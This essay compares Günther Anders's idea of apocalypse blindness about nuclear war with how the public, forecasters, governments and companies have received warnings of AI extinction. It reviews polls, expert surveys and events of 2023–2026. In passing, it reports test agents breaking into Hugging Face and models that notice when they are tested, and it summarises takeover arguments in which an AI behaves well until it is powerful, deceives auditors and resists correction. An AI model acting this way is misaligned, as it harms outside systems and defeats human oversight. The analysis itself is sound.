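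People who warn of AI often reply with an example from chess. A beginner cannot say which moves a grandmaster will use to beat him, but he can be sure that he will lose. This is a good reply up to a point, but the beginner is sure because chess has fixed rules and grandmasters have beaten beginners countless times, and neither is true of a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Hecker noticed a related gap in the argument. It starts from a loose definition of superintelligence, as something smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, but derives the system's behaviour from a much narrower idea of intelligence, taken from economics, as the efficient pursuit of a goal. A system could perhaps be smarter than people in practically every field without pursuing a goal efficiently.

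The opposite inference, that anyone who doubts the warning must be blind to the danger, does more damage. The Political Theology Network essay that calls Anders a prophet holds that people dismiss those who warn about AI as they once dismissed him. It describes those who dismiss prophets as "without ears to hear", and adds that people recognise a prophet only well after the fact. On this view, both agreement and disagreement confirm the warning. Anders had reasoned about Eatherly's sanity in the same way, taking both Eatherly's outbursts and his patience as signs of health.

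The rule for how evidence should change an opinion shows what is wrong here. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. When people turn out to be calm, the odds that there is a real danger to which they are blind, and not simply no danger, change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(calm, if there is a danger and people are blind to it) ÷ P(calm, if there is no danger)

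Suppose people who are blind to a danger have a 90 per cent chance of being calm. People with nothing to fear would be just as likely to be calm, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and seeing that people are calm leaves the odds of danger unchanged. Public calm is therefore not evidence of a hidden danger. It is not evidence against one either, unless people would probably have noticed the danger if it existed.

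Sceptics sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. Bareis and colleagues find an "almost messianic confidence" in some of the papers they reviewed, and Spiegel traces the fear of AI to fiction and to the prestige of famous physicists. Both accounts may be right, but people can believe something true for bad reasons.

The diagnosis becomes testable again if it covers only people who accept that AI may well end humanity. They would suffer from apocalypse blindness if they neither feared that outcome nor acted on it more than they would if they thought AI harmless. Even inaction is weak evidence by itself, because people who see nothing useful to do may be helpless rather than blind. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could set off conflicts, with movements for and against it, before any such system exists. Anders would instead have expected most people to carry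 on as before. He was right about people who put the chance of extinction at one in ten if they worry, vote and choose their jobs just like people who put it at zero, even though they could do something about it.

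## What surveys and experiments show about public fear

A person who does nothing about a possible end of humanity may not believe that the danger is real, may believe in it but feel little fear, or may be afraid and still not act, perhaps because he sees nothing useful to do. All three look like calm from the outside, but interviewers can tell them apart by asking people how likely they think the disaster is, how much they worry about it and what they have done.

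Anders claimed that people knew, but did not feel, how terrible a nuclear war would be. He paid much less attention to how likely they thought such a war was, and someone who thinks a nuclear war would destroy everything but will never happen has little reason to be afraid.

### Americans and the bomb

In the mid-1980s, when fear of nuclear war was high again, the social psychologist Susan Fiske collected the American evidence in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She drew on more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of adults.

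On balance, people thought a nuclear war unlikely. In 1983 about a quarter of Americans told Gallup that one was very unlikely in the next ten years, a quarter said fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of one in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s.

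Fiske concluded that people in effect put their chance of dying in a nuclear attack at one in three. The calculation is rough, because it combines different samples, but a much smaller chance would still be alarming. She compared the average citizen with a friend of hers who had cancer and similar odds. When asked, the friend said she was afraid, but she seldom thought about it and lived as before. Americans likewise reported fear and sadness when an interviewer raised nuclear war, but otherwise did not worry much. Although 77 per cent favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, most of them signed no petition, wrote to no politician and gave no money. A year later, Fiske's *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* presented the same mismatch to her fellow psychologists.

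The way people imagined nuclear war also fits Anders's account. In telephone interviews, they described it in abstract terms about twice as much as in concrete ones, and they spoke more of material ruin than of human suffering. One of them said, "All the beautiful things will be gone." Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human misery.

People also rarely brought up the bomb unprompted. For decades Gallup has asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without offering a list of answers. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick studied this question and the threat of nuclear war in 1986. Few Americans named nuclear war except during a few years in the mid-1980s, and even then they were a minority. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in June 1985, 23 per cent of 1,528 adults named fear of war and international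 unrest, while 21 per cent named unemployment. In January 1986, 11 per cent specifically named nuclear war and the arms race, the same share as named the budget deficit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

The wording of Gallup's question explains some of this. Gallup asks about this country today, so a person who dreads something that may happen to the whole world in twenty years could honestly answer "unemployment". Yeager, Larson and colleagues tested this with global warming in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011). Hardly anyone mentioned it in answer to the usual question, but about a quarter named global warming or the environment when asked what would be the world's most serious problem in the future if nobody did anything about it.

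### The years when people were afraid

In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) describes a period that fits Anders's account badly. He reports that 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959. By 1965 only 16 per cent did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list. Boyer's footnote cites both Gallup and a book on Americans' hopes and fears, so the two figures may answer different questions. But other signs of fear faded too. Magazines printed far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

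Americans seem to have been very frightened in the same years in which Anders called mankind blind. Boyer lists Anders's *Dissent* essay among the representative writings of that anxious time. Anders could reply that these people feared fallout or a war over Berlin, not the end of mankind. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the fear then went away, since the arms race continued after the test ban of 1963. If the danger had been too large to feel, it would have been too large in 1959 as well. People apparently became calm because they took the treaty and a thaw between the superpowers as signs that someone was dealing with the problem.

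Later surveys show little worry again. Senator Richard Lugar made nuclear terrorism the central issue of a failed presidential campaign in the 1990s. Pew Research Center's *Public Apathetic about Nuclear Terrorism* later reported that 72 per cent of Americans saw a chance that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction on an American city, but only 13 per cent worried about it a great deal and 59 per cent were not worried. CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal* discusses a 2020 survey for the Red Cross in which most millennials named corruption and unemployment among the world's most important issues, and nuclear war came far down the list. Researchers have not tracked these attitudes systematically. Kause et al. (2026) mapped the studies of how people respond to nuclear weapons and found renewed interest in the subject but not yet a coherent research community.

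### Who acted

Fiske also compared ordinary people with the few who campaigned against nuclear weapons. The campaigners' attitudes were only somewhat more extreme. They differed mainly in how often and how vividly they thought about nuclear war, and in their belief that citizens working together could prevent it. They thought about it for several minutes a day and pictured it in detail, with screaming people and miles of rubble.

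The pictures support Anders, though they may be a result of activism as well as a cause of it. The belief that citizens could prevent a war fits his account less well. Most other people lacked that belief, and Fiske thought their calm was not irrational if they were right that nothing they did would matter. She admitted that nobody knows whether they were right.

Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought nuclear war likely, but they believed they could live through it and reported no worry about it. They had at least as much reason as the campaigners to imagine the war, and imagining it led them to prepare for it.

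Fiske warned her colleagues about the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others share one's own attitudes. A researcher who is terrified of nuclear war easily concludes that everyone else must be suppressing the same terror. The warning also applies to Anders, who relied largely on his own feelings to infer what other people had failed to feel.

### What people tell pollsters about AI

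In mid-2025, 43 per cent of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

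Fear probably rose between the two polls, but the second question was also easier to agree with, because something can potentially threaten human survival without being at all likely to end it. The threat also need not come from an AI with its own goals. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

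An online poll by the research firm Public First, conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, comes closer to measuring belief. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that of 2,064 American adults, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian account of the same poll, adds that 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent none. Trump and Harris voters differed little, and 17 per cent of each chose "almost certainly".

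If these answers are sincere, about one American adult in six expects AI to destroy humanity. It is hard to believe that so many people expect this as they expect winter to come. In 2024, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions about rare and distant events, described how much such answers depend on the form of the question. When his team asked members of the public to type in a percentage, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. Among others, who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a lightning strike, and then answered in odds, the median was about 1 in 30 million. Most people evidently have no settled figure in mind, so a poll with five answer options cannot measure one.

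Poll answers also depend on the news, and the September polls followed public warnings from current and former Anthropic employees and a call by the company's head to slow down. Such concern may fade, as it did in the United States after 1963. In 2025 hardly anyone named AI in reply to Gallup's open question, where "advancement of computers and technology" usually got about 1 per cent or less. The late 2026 result for that question would be better evidence of whether people feel the fear unprompted than another poll that itself mentions human survival.

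Most Americans do want AI companies to go more slowly. Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies in the United States should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found Americans in favour of slowing development but not of stopping it. Public First asked about a pause, and 48 per cent wanted one, 31 per cent wanted development to continue and 22 per cent did not know. A milder option evidently attracts many people who would not choose a full stop. (The Russian report gives similar figures for Britain, Canada, France and Germany, between 45 and 51 per cent. It presents them as the share who see a risk, but its American figure matches support for a pause, so it has probably mislabelled them.)

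Seventy-seven per cent of respondents would stop or slow AI, coincidentally the same share that wanted a nuclear freeze in the 1980s. But Americans wanted a freeze only if the Soviet Union joined it, whereas the options on AI concerned only American companies. Some of those who would stop or slow AI might change their minds if an interviewer mentioned China.

### What experts and forecasters expect

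Experts disagree about the risk, which makes the public's answers harder to judge. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Those asked for the chance that future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Others were asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. The outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes together, so even specialists' estimates are not firm. Only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more willing to reply.

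In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts on global dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting political and economic events over months or a few years. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and the chance of extinction by then, defined as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

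| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts on that danger | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.07% |

Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to end humanity, though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a lesser catastrophe. Even the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at about 1 in 180. Few people who study the subject now seem to share Anders's certainty.

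The experts and superforecasters debated for months and could win money for persuasive arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. Superforecasters are used to questions that can be settled soon, so their record may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. They have also underestimated AI progress. They gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is evidence against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI improves, but weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill everyone.

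The superforecasters are calm because they do not think extinction will happen. They have spent more hours thinking about it than almost anyone who fears it, so it would be odd to call them blind to the apocalypse.

### Making people picture it

In November 1983 American television showed *The Day After*, the film that had depressed Reagan a month earlier. The broadcast was a very large test of whether picturing a nuclear war makes people fear it and act. Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of its effects. Viewers thought more about nuclear war, expected fewer survivors and were more pessimistic about food and medical care, and some worried more. But many studies found no change in their views on arms control or defence spending, their estimates of how likely nuclear war was, or their belief that they could do anything about it. Some viewers telephoned antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information,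 but Congress and the White House did not receive large numbers of letters.

The extra attention faded within weeks. People who had not watched the film also thought more about nuclear war, so the publicity probably had more effect than the images. An older documentary with footage of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had similar results in 1970, raising anxiety without changing policy preferences. The newer film may have failed to change them partly because most Americans already supported a freeze, which left little room for persuasion. It also did not tell viewers what to do, and research on fear appeals suggests that such guidance matters a great deal.

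Nothing on that scale exists for AI, and the closest experiments vary which danger people read about, not how vivid the description is. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. They find that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health.

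Anders would have seen the avoidance of death in this result. A simpler explanation is that people think unemployment is more likely than extinction. The largest experiments on the subject make it possible to compare the two explanations, because the researchers asked separately how likely a harm was and how much it would matter.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, which was extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the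 tone would be the same for each topic.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, although a reduction would be expected if such warnings distract people. In one result from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted *p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Five headlines are a brief exposure, and people's answers a minute later are a poor guide to what a newspaper or a parliament neglects over several years.

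In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants thought extinction clearly less likely within ten years than present harms such as bias, misinformation or lost jobs. That supports the simpler explanation that people worry less about extinction because they think it less likely. But when asked how significant each outcome would be *if it happened*, the same participants rated extinction about as high as those harms. Nobody who had taken in what extinction means could think them equally significant. The scale stopped at ten, however, so someone who had given misinformation a nine could rate extinction only one point higher, and people often use such scales carelessly. Even so, this is the closest thing in the AI surveys to the failure Anders described, and it resembles the scope neglect that psychologists find when they ask about birds or drinking water.

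### Belief, feeling and action compared

The surveys on nuclear war mostly support Anders's claim that people believed in the danger without feeling it. Americans in the 1980s thought that a war had a real chance of happening and would probably kill them, but they seldom worried about it. They also partly fit the third condition, because they felt fear when the subject came up and saw no way to act on it. The surveys give little support to his explanation that the danger was too large to feel, since fear was high in 1959 and fell while the arsenals grew.

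For AI, weak belief explains more than belief without feeling does. Most Americans say they are concerned, but their estimates of how likely extinction is are unstable, and they expect other harms to come first. Majorities tell pollsters they favour slowing AI down, which is at least a first step towards acting. Belief without feeling may be common among people who are convinced of the danger, but these surveys do not separate them from everyone else.

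How much fear is fitting depends on the size of the risk. Spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent by 2100 comes to about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from AI in any one year. An American's yearly chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,500. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure and worries less about AI than about driving is ranking the risks to his own life correctly, though he may still be neglecting the risk to everyone else. With the experts' 3 per cent, the yearly chance of dying from AI is about 1 in 2,600, roughly three times that of dying on the road, and worrying less about AI than about driving begins to look like the blindness Anders described.

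## How warnings of AI extinction have been received

People who warn of extinction by AI have found it much easier to get attention than Anders did. Since 2023, prime ministers have invited them to summits, and the heads of the largest AI companies have signed one of their statements. Anders once had to ask Arendt to point out one of his newspaper articles to a famous philosopher.

### The letter and the sentence of 2023

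In an open letter published in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. One reason it gave was the danger of "loss of control of our civilization". More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

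Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose research the letter cited, replied that it drew attention to imaginary digital minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said states should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. People at a White House briefing laughed when a reporter read out his prediction that everyone on Earth would die.

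No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and Musk had registered a new AI company in the month the letter was published.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It did not say how to reduce the risk, so people who disagreed about much else could sign it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

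Governments took more notice of this sentence than of the letter. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each founded an institute to test such models, and President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs.

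Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Even at their most worried, governments had only measured risks and asked for reports. None had told a company to stop, though the one-sentence warning had not included that demand either.

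### The book of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claimed that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They wanted a treaty under which inspectors would monitor anyone who owned more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and states could destroy data centres that broke the rules. The book sold well, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended it.

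Some reviewers disliked the book's tone as much as its claim. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker's review in the *Atlantic* was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

Others examined the argument. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that imperfect control over an AI's goals would not necessarily lead it to try to take over, and that weaker systems would give people many chances to learn. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the book relied on a very sudden leap in intelligence but hardly defended that assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares address this in the book, arguing that however gradual progress is, some system will be the first one strong enough to kill everyone, and nobody can test a method of control on it beforehand. This answer has some merit, but its strength depends on how closely the last safe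 system resembles the first deadly one.

No government proposed the treaty. Two weeks after publication, California adopted a law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but legislators had been working on it for months. In October the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants the technology and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 100,000 people signed that statement.

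### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026) reports that several thousand employees of competing laboratories then signed an open letter calling for a "managed slowdown".

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to give AI the goals its makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that current models posed no such threat, but Anthropic did not yet have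 a plan for superintelligence.

Others soon joined them. Paul Christiano, who developed a widely used method of training chatbots from human ratings, saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development, and Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed some agreement with it.

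President Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development, blaming "negative forces" and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump telephoned a conference where Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, was speaking, called the matter "a hoax" and said, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world."

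Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump presented a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", the term he wants officials to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that under the accord each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all three. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, and Nadella attended without signing.

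Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no method of testing. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus points out that it does not mention slowing down, although Amodei, who signed it, had asked for a slowdown 17 days earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

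This is a little harsh. People who warn about AI had long asked for outside auditors, and the accord also asks companies to make sure their models do not break into other people's computers. The accord is a reasonable, if toothless, response to what had happened that summer, but it offers much less to someone who fears a system that can deceive its auditors.

The talks with China followed a similar course. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that in late September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Within a week, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury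 Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Anders, who thought a computer had taken over General MacArthur's decision about war, would have welcomed the idea. Such an agreement limits what governments hand over to AI, but it would not stop an AI system from taking control without permission.

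In November Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that if laboratories build as fast as they can, an AI takeover is about as likely as not. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that Hinton found Christiano's talks terrifying and planned to relay their message to a group of government leaders to see how they would react. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity staying in control of something a thousand times smarter. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

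These warnings agree less than they seem to. A chance *p* over several years, spread evenly, is equal to a yearly chance of

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/years)

| Person | Outcome | Stated chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 (La Nouvelle Tribune) | Human extinction | 10–20% in 30 years | 0.35–0.7% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 (IBTimes Australia) | AI kills everyone | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1% |
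| Christiano, September 2026 (La Nouvelle Tribune) | Catastrophic loss of control | 15% in 3 years | 5% |

Christiano's yearly figure is at least seven times Hinton's. The figures differ partly because they cover different outcomes, since people could lose control of AI and survive, and partly because they were given two years apart. La Nouvelle Tribune rightly calls them subjective, as both are personal guesses.

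### Doomsayers and believers

Like Anders, people who warn of extinction by AI have often been told that they offer emotion or religion in place of argument. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best case for this criticism in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the fear of AI had turned into a cult, and asked what its testable hypothesis was and what would show that it was wrong.

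Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence, and they expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is powerful enough not to. A year without disaster or a well-behaved model is therefore not evidence against their warning. Anders's readers likewise could not treat years without nuclear war as evidence against his.

People who warn of extinction can reply that some of their testable claims have come true. Coxon says models that notice when someone is testing them once seemed like science fiction and are now routine, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This supports an early step in the argument, but the later steps, in which a system resists correction and wins, remain untested.

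The label "doomer" has also spread to people who never mentioned extinction. Struyk (2025) reported in *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears* that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used "doomer cult" in June 2025 for people who wanted stricter regulation and, in his view, exaggerated the likely loss of jobs. Used this broadly, the word conveys little more than Sacks's disagreement with them.

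On the whole, the charge of emotion fits Anders better. He wanted to frighten people and made this a principle, while Hubinger and Christiano mostly offer percentages. Coxon's thread was more emotional, and The Indian Express' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports one reader's complaint that it offered "zero solutions". Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on making models more capable, but the line about everyone dying spread much more widely. If the research on fear appeals is right, it was most important for people to hear about the proposed ban.

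### Warning as advertising

Anders had no financial interest in the bomb, but AI companies sell the technology they warn about. When a company says its product is dangerous enough to end the world, it is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, and investors may mainly hear the claim about power.

Andreessen also charged that supporters of AI regulation include both "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers supported it because they sold more. In Andreessen's view, the Baptists are researchers who fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who would profit from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks repeated the charge in September 2026, when he said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture".

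The companies' behaviour partly supports this. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, while OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law, as *Time* later revealed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a safety bill in California, and the governor vetoed it. Computertrends cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test one of its models before release. The American government may have wanted it to refuse, but nobody has confirmed this.

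Coxon anticipated the charge and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Mint reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, so a higher price for the company would have earned him nothing. Altman said in September 2026 that he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and later that month OpenAI decided not to release a new model. Companies do not usually advertise a product by withholding it, but one that is too dangerous to sell can sound impressive. When OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, critics called this a publicity stunt, and the full release nine months later did little visible harm.

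Trump and Sacks also contradict each other. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would ruin these companies, they are not asking for it in order to get rich. Sacks suggested another selfish motive, fear of lawsuits after a damaging cyberattack. If the companies do fear this, they must think such an attack fairly likely, which is a reason to take at least the nearer danger seriously.

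Their opponents have interests as well, since Andreessen invests in AI companies and Huang sold them chips. With the bomb, people could largely ignore motives and look only at the evidence, because scientists anywhere could measure fallout. But some of the evidence about AI is inside the companies, where outsiders can't see it. Sacks wrote to the companies' leaders, "I don't see what you see in the lab." People who cannot check a claim have good reason to ask what the person making it stands to gain. That question would matter much less if outside evaluators had free access to the laboratories.

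Critics who say that warnings of AI extinction distract from present harms often also call the warnings advertising. Gebru and her colleagues made the distraction argument in 2023, as did the journal *Nature*, in an editorial that asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The argument is that legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no reliable distracting effect on readers, though they could not test the effect on parliaments.

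Events in Washington in 2025 also count against the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, because politicians who dismiss the warnings do not necessarily deal with those harms instead. While Sacks was mocking people who warned of extinction, Trump was supporting a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, including laws against biased hiring software and sexual deepfakes. The Senate removed this ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

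### Political labels

In September 2026 Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and warned "Traitors" to beware. WYSO notes that he did not explain who the "negative forces" he mentioned were. On the left, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of human-level AI, and much of the fear of it, grew out of a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

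Johnson stated the argument behind Trump's label more soberly: if the United States slows down and China does not, China gets the most powerful systems and can dictate terms. Jaspers had raised the same difficulty about one side disarming alone. Amodei's answer is that democracies should coordinate first and then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Negotiation resolves this difficulty only if each side can check what the other is doing, which is harder with AI than with missiles.

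The label poorly describes the people who give these warnings. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The September 2026 poll for Politico found that Trump and Harris voters feared AI about equally. West German Social Democrats had better grounds for suspicion in 1959, but they were only an opposition party, whereas Trump made his accusation as a president with power over the companies. If he repeats it often enough, voters may yet divide along party lines.

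### Agreement without action

The contrast between what people say and what they do most closely matches Anders's experience. In September 2026 about three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should slow down or stop. The same month their government promised to do the opposite, and Congress was too divided to act. West Germans had likewise told pollsters they rejected nuclear weapons and then got a government that wanted them.

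The company leaders agreed even more warmly and changed less than they might have. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and concludes that he and Coxon never disagreed about the facts. That conclusion is too strong, because although they agree about the danger, they seem to differ on whether a careful company reduces it by staying in the race, which is also a question of fact.

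When leaders said they wanted to slow down, Sacks wrote "Go ahead" and told them to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He was right that nothing prevents a single company from slowing down. But a company that does so alone may only hand the lead to a rival, and companies that agree to do so together may break competition law. This explains the gap between what leaders say and what they do without assuming that they fail to feel the danger, since each of them could be thoroughly frightened and still wait for the others.

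Officials and the public also came to the subject late, though how late depends on the starting date. In 1951, 72 years before the summit at Bletchley Park, the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. But governments could have done little about it then, when computers could barely play chess. Counting from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, the delay was nine years. By comparison, English readers waited 69 years for a full translation of Anders's book.

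### Researchers who regret or resign

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying the world was in peril, and Coxon followed in September. All three differ from Eatherly more than they resemble him, though writers could present any of them as his successor.

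Unlike Eatherly, who spoke out when he could offer Hiroshima only an apology, the researchers are warning people before any catastrophe. People can still act on what they say, though nobody can yet show that they are right. The researchers also understand the technology, and Hinton helped to invent the methods that he now fears. Eatherly knew about weather, and fifteen years after the bombing he believed that the bomb had missed a bridge.

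The public has also treated Hinton and Coxon very differently from Eatherly. A hospital locked Eatherly up and his doctor told him to stop writing. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics the year after he left Google, and governments ask for his advice. Coxon gave interviews to CNN and the *Wall Street Journal* within days, and paddo counts 169 million views of Coxon's thread, though one person can account for many views. His former colleagues did not call him ill or disloyal, and several said in public that he was right.

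Journalists asked Coxon what he had to gain, which was one of Huie's questions about Eatherly. Coxon could answer with the date his shares would have vested. Eatherly had no such answer, because Huie suspected him of wanting attention, and every confession brought him more of it.

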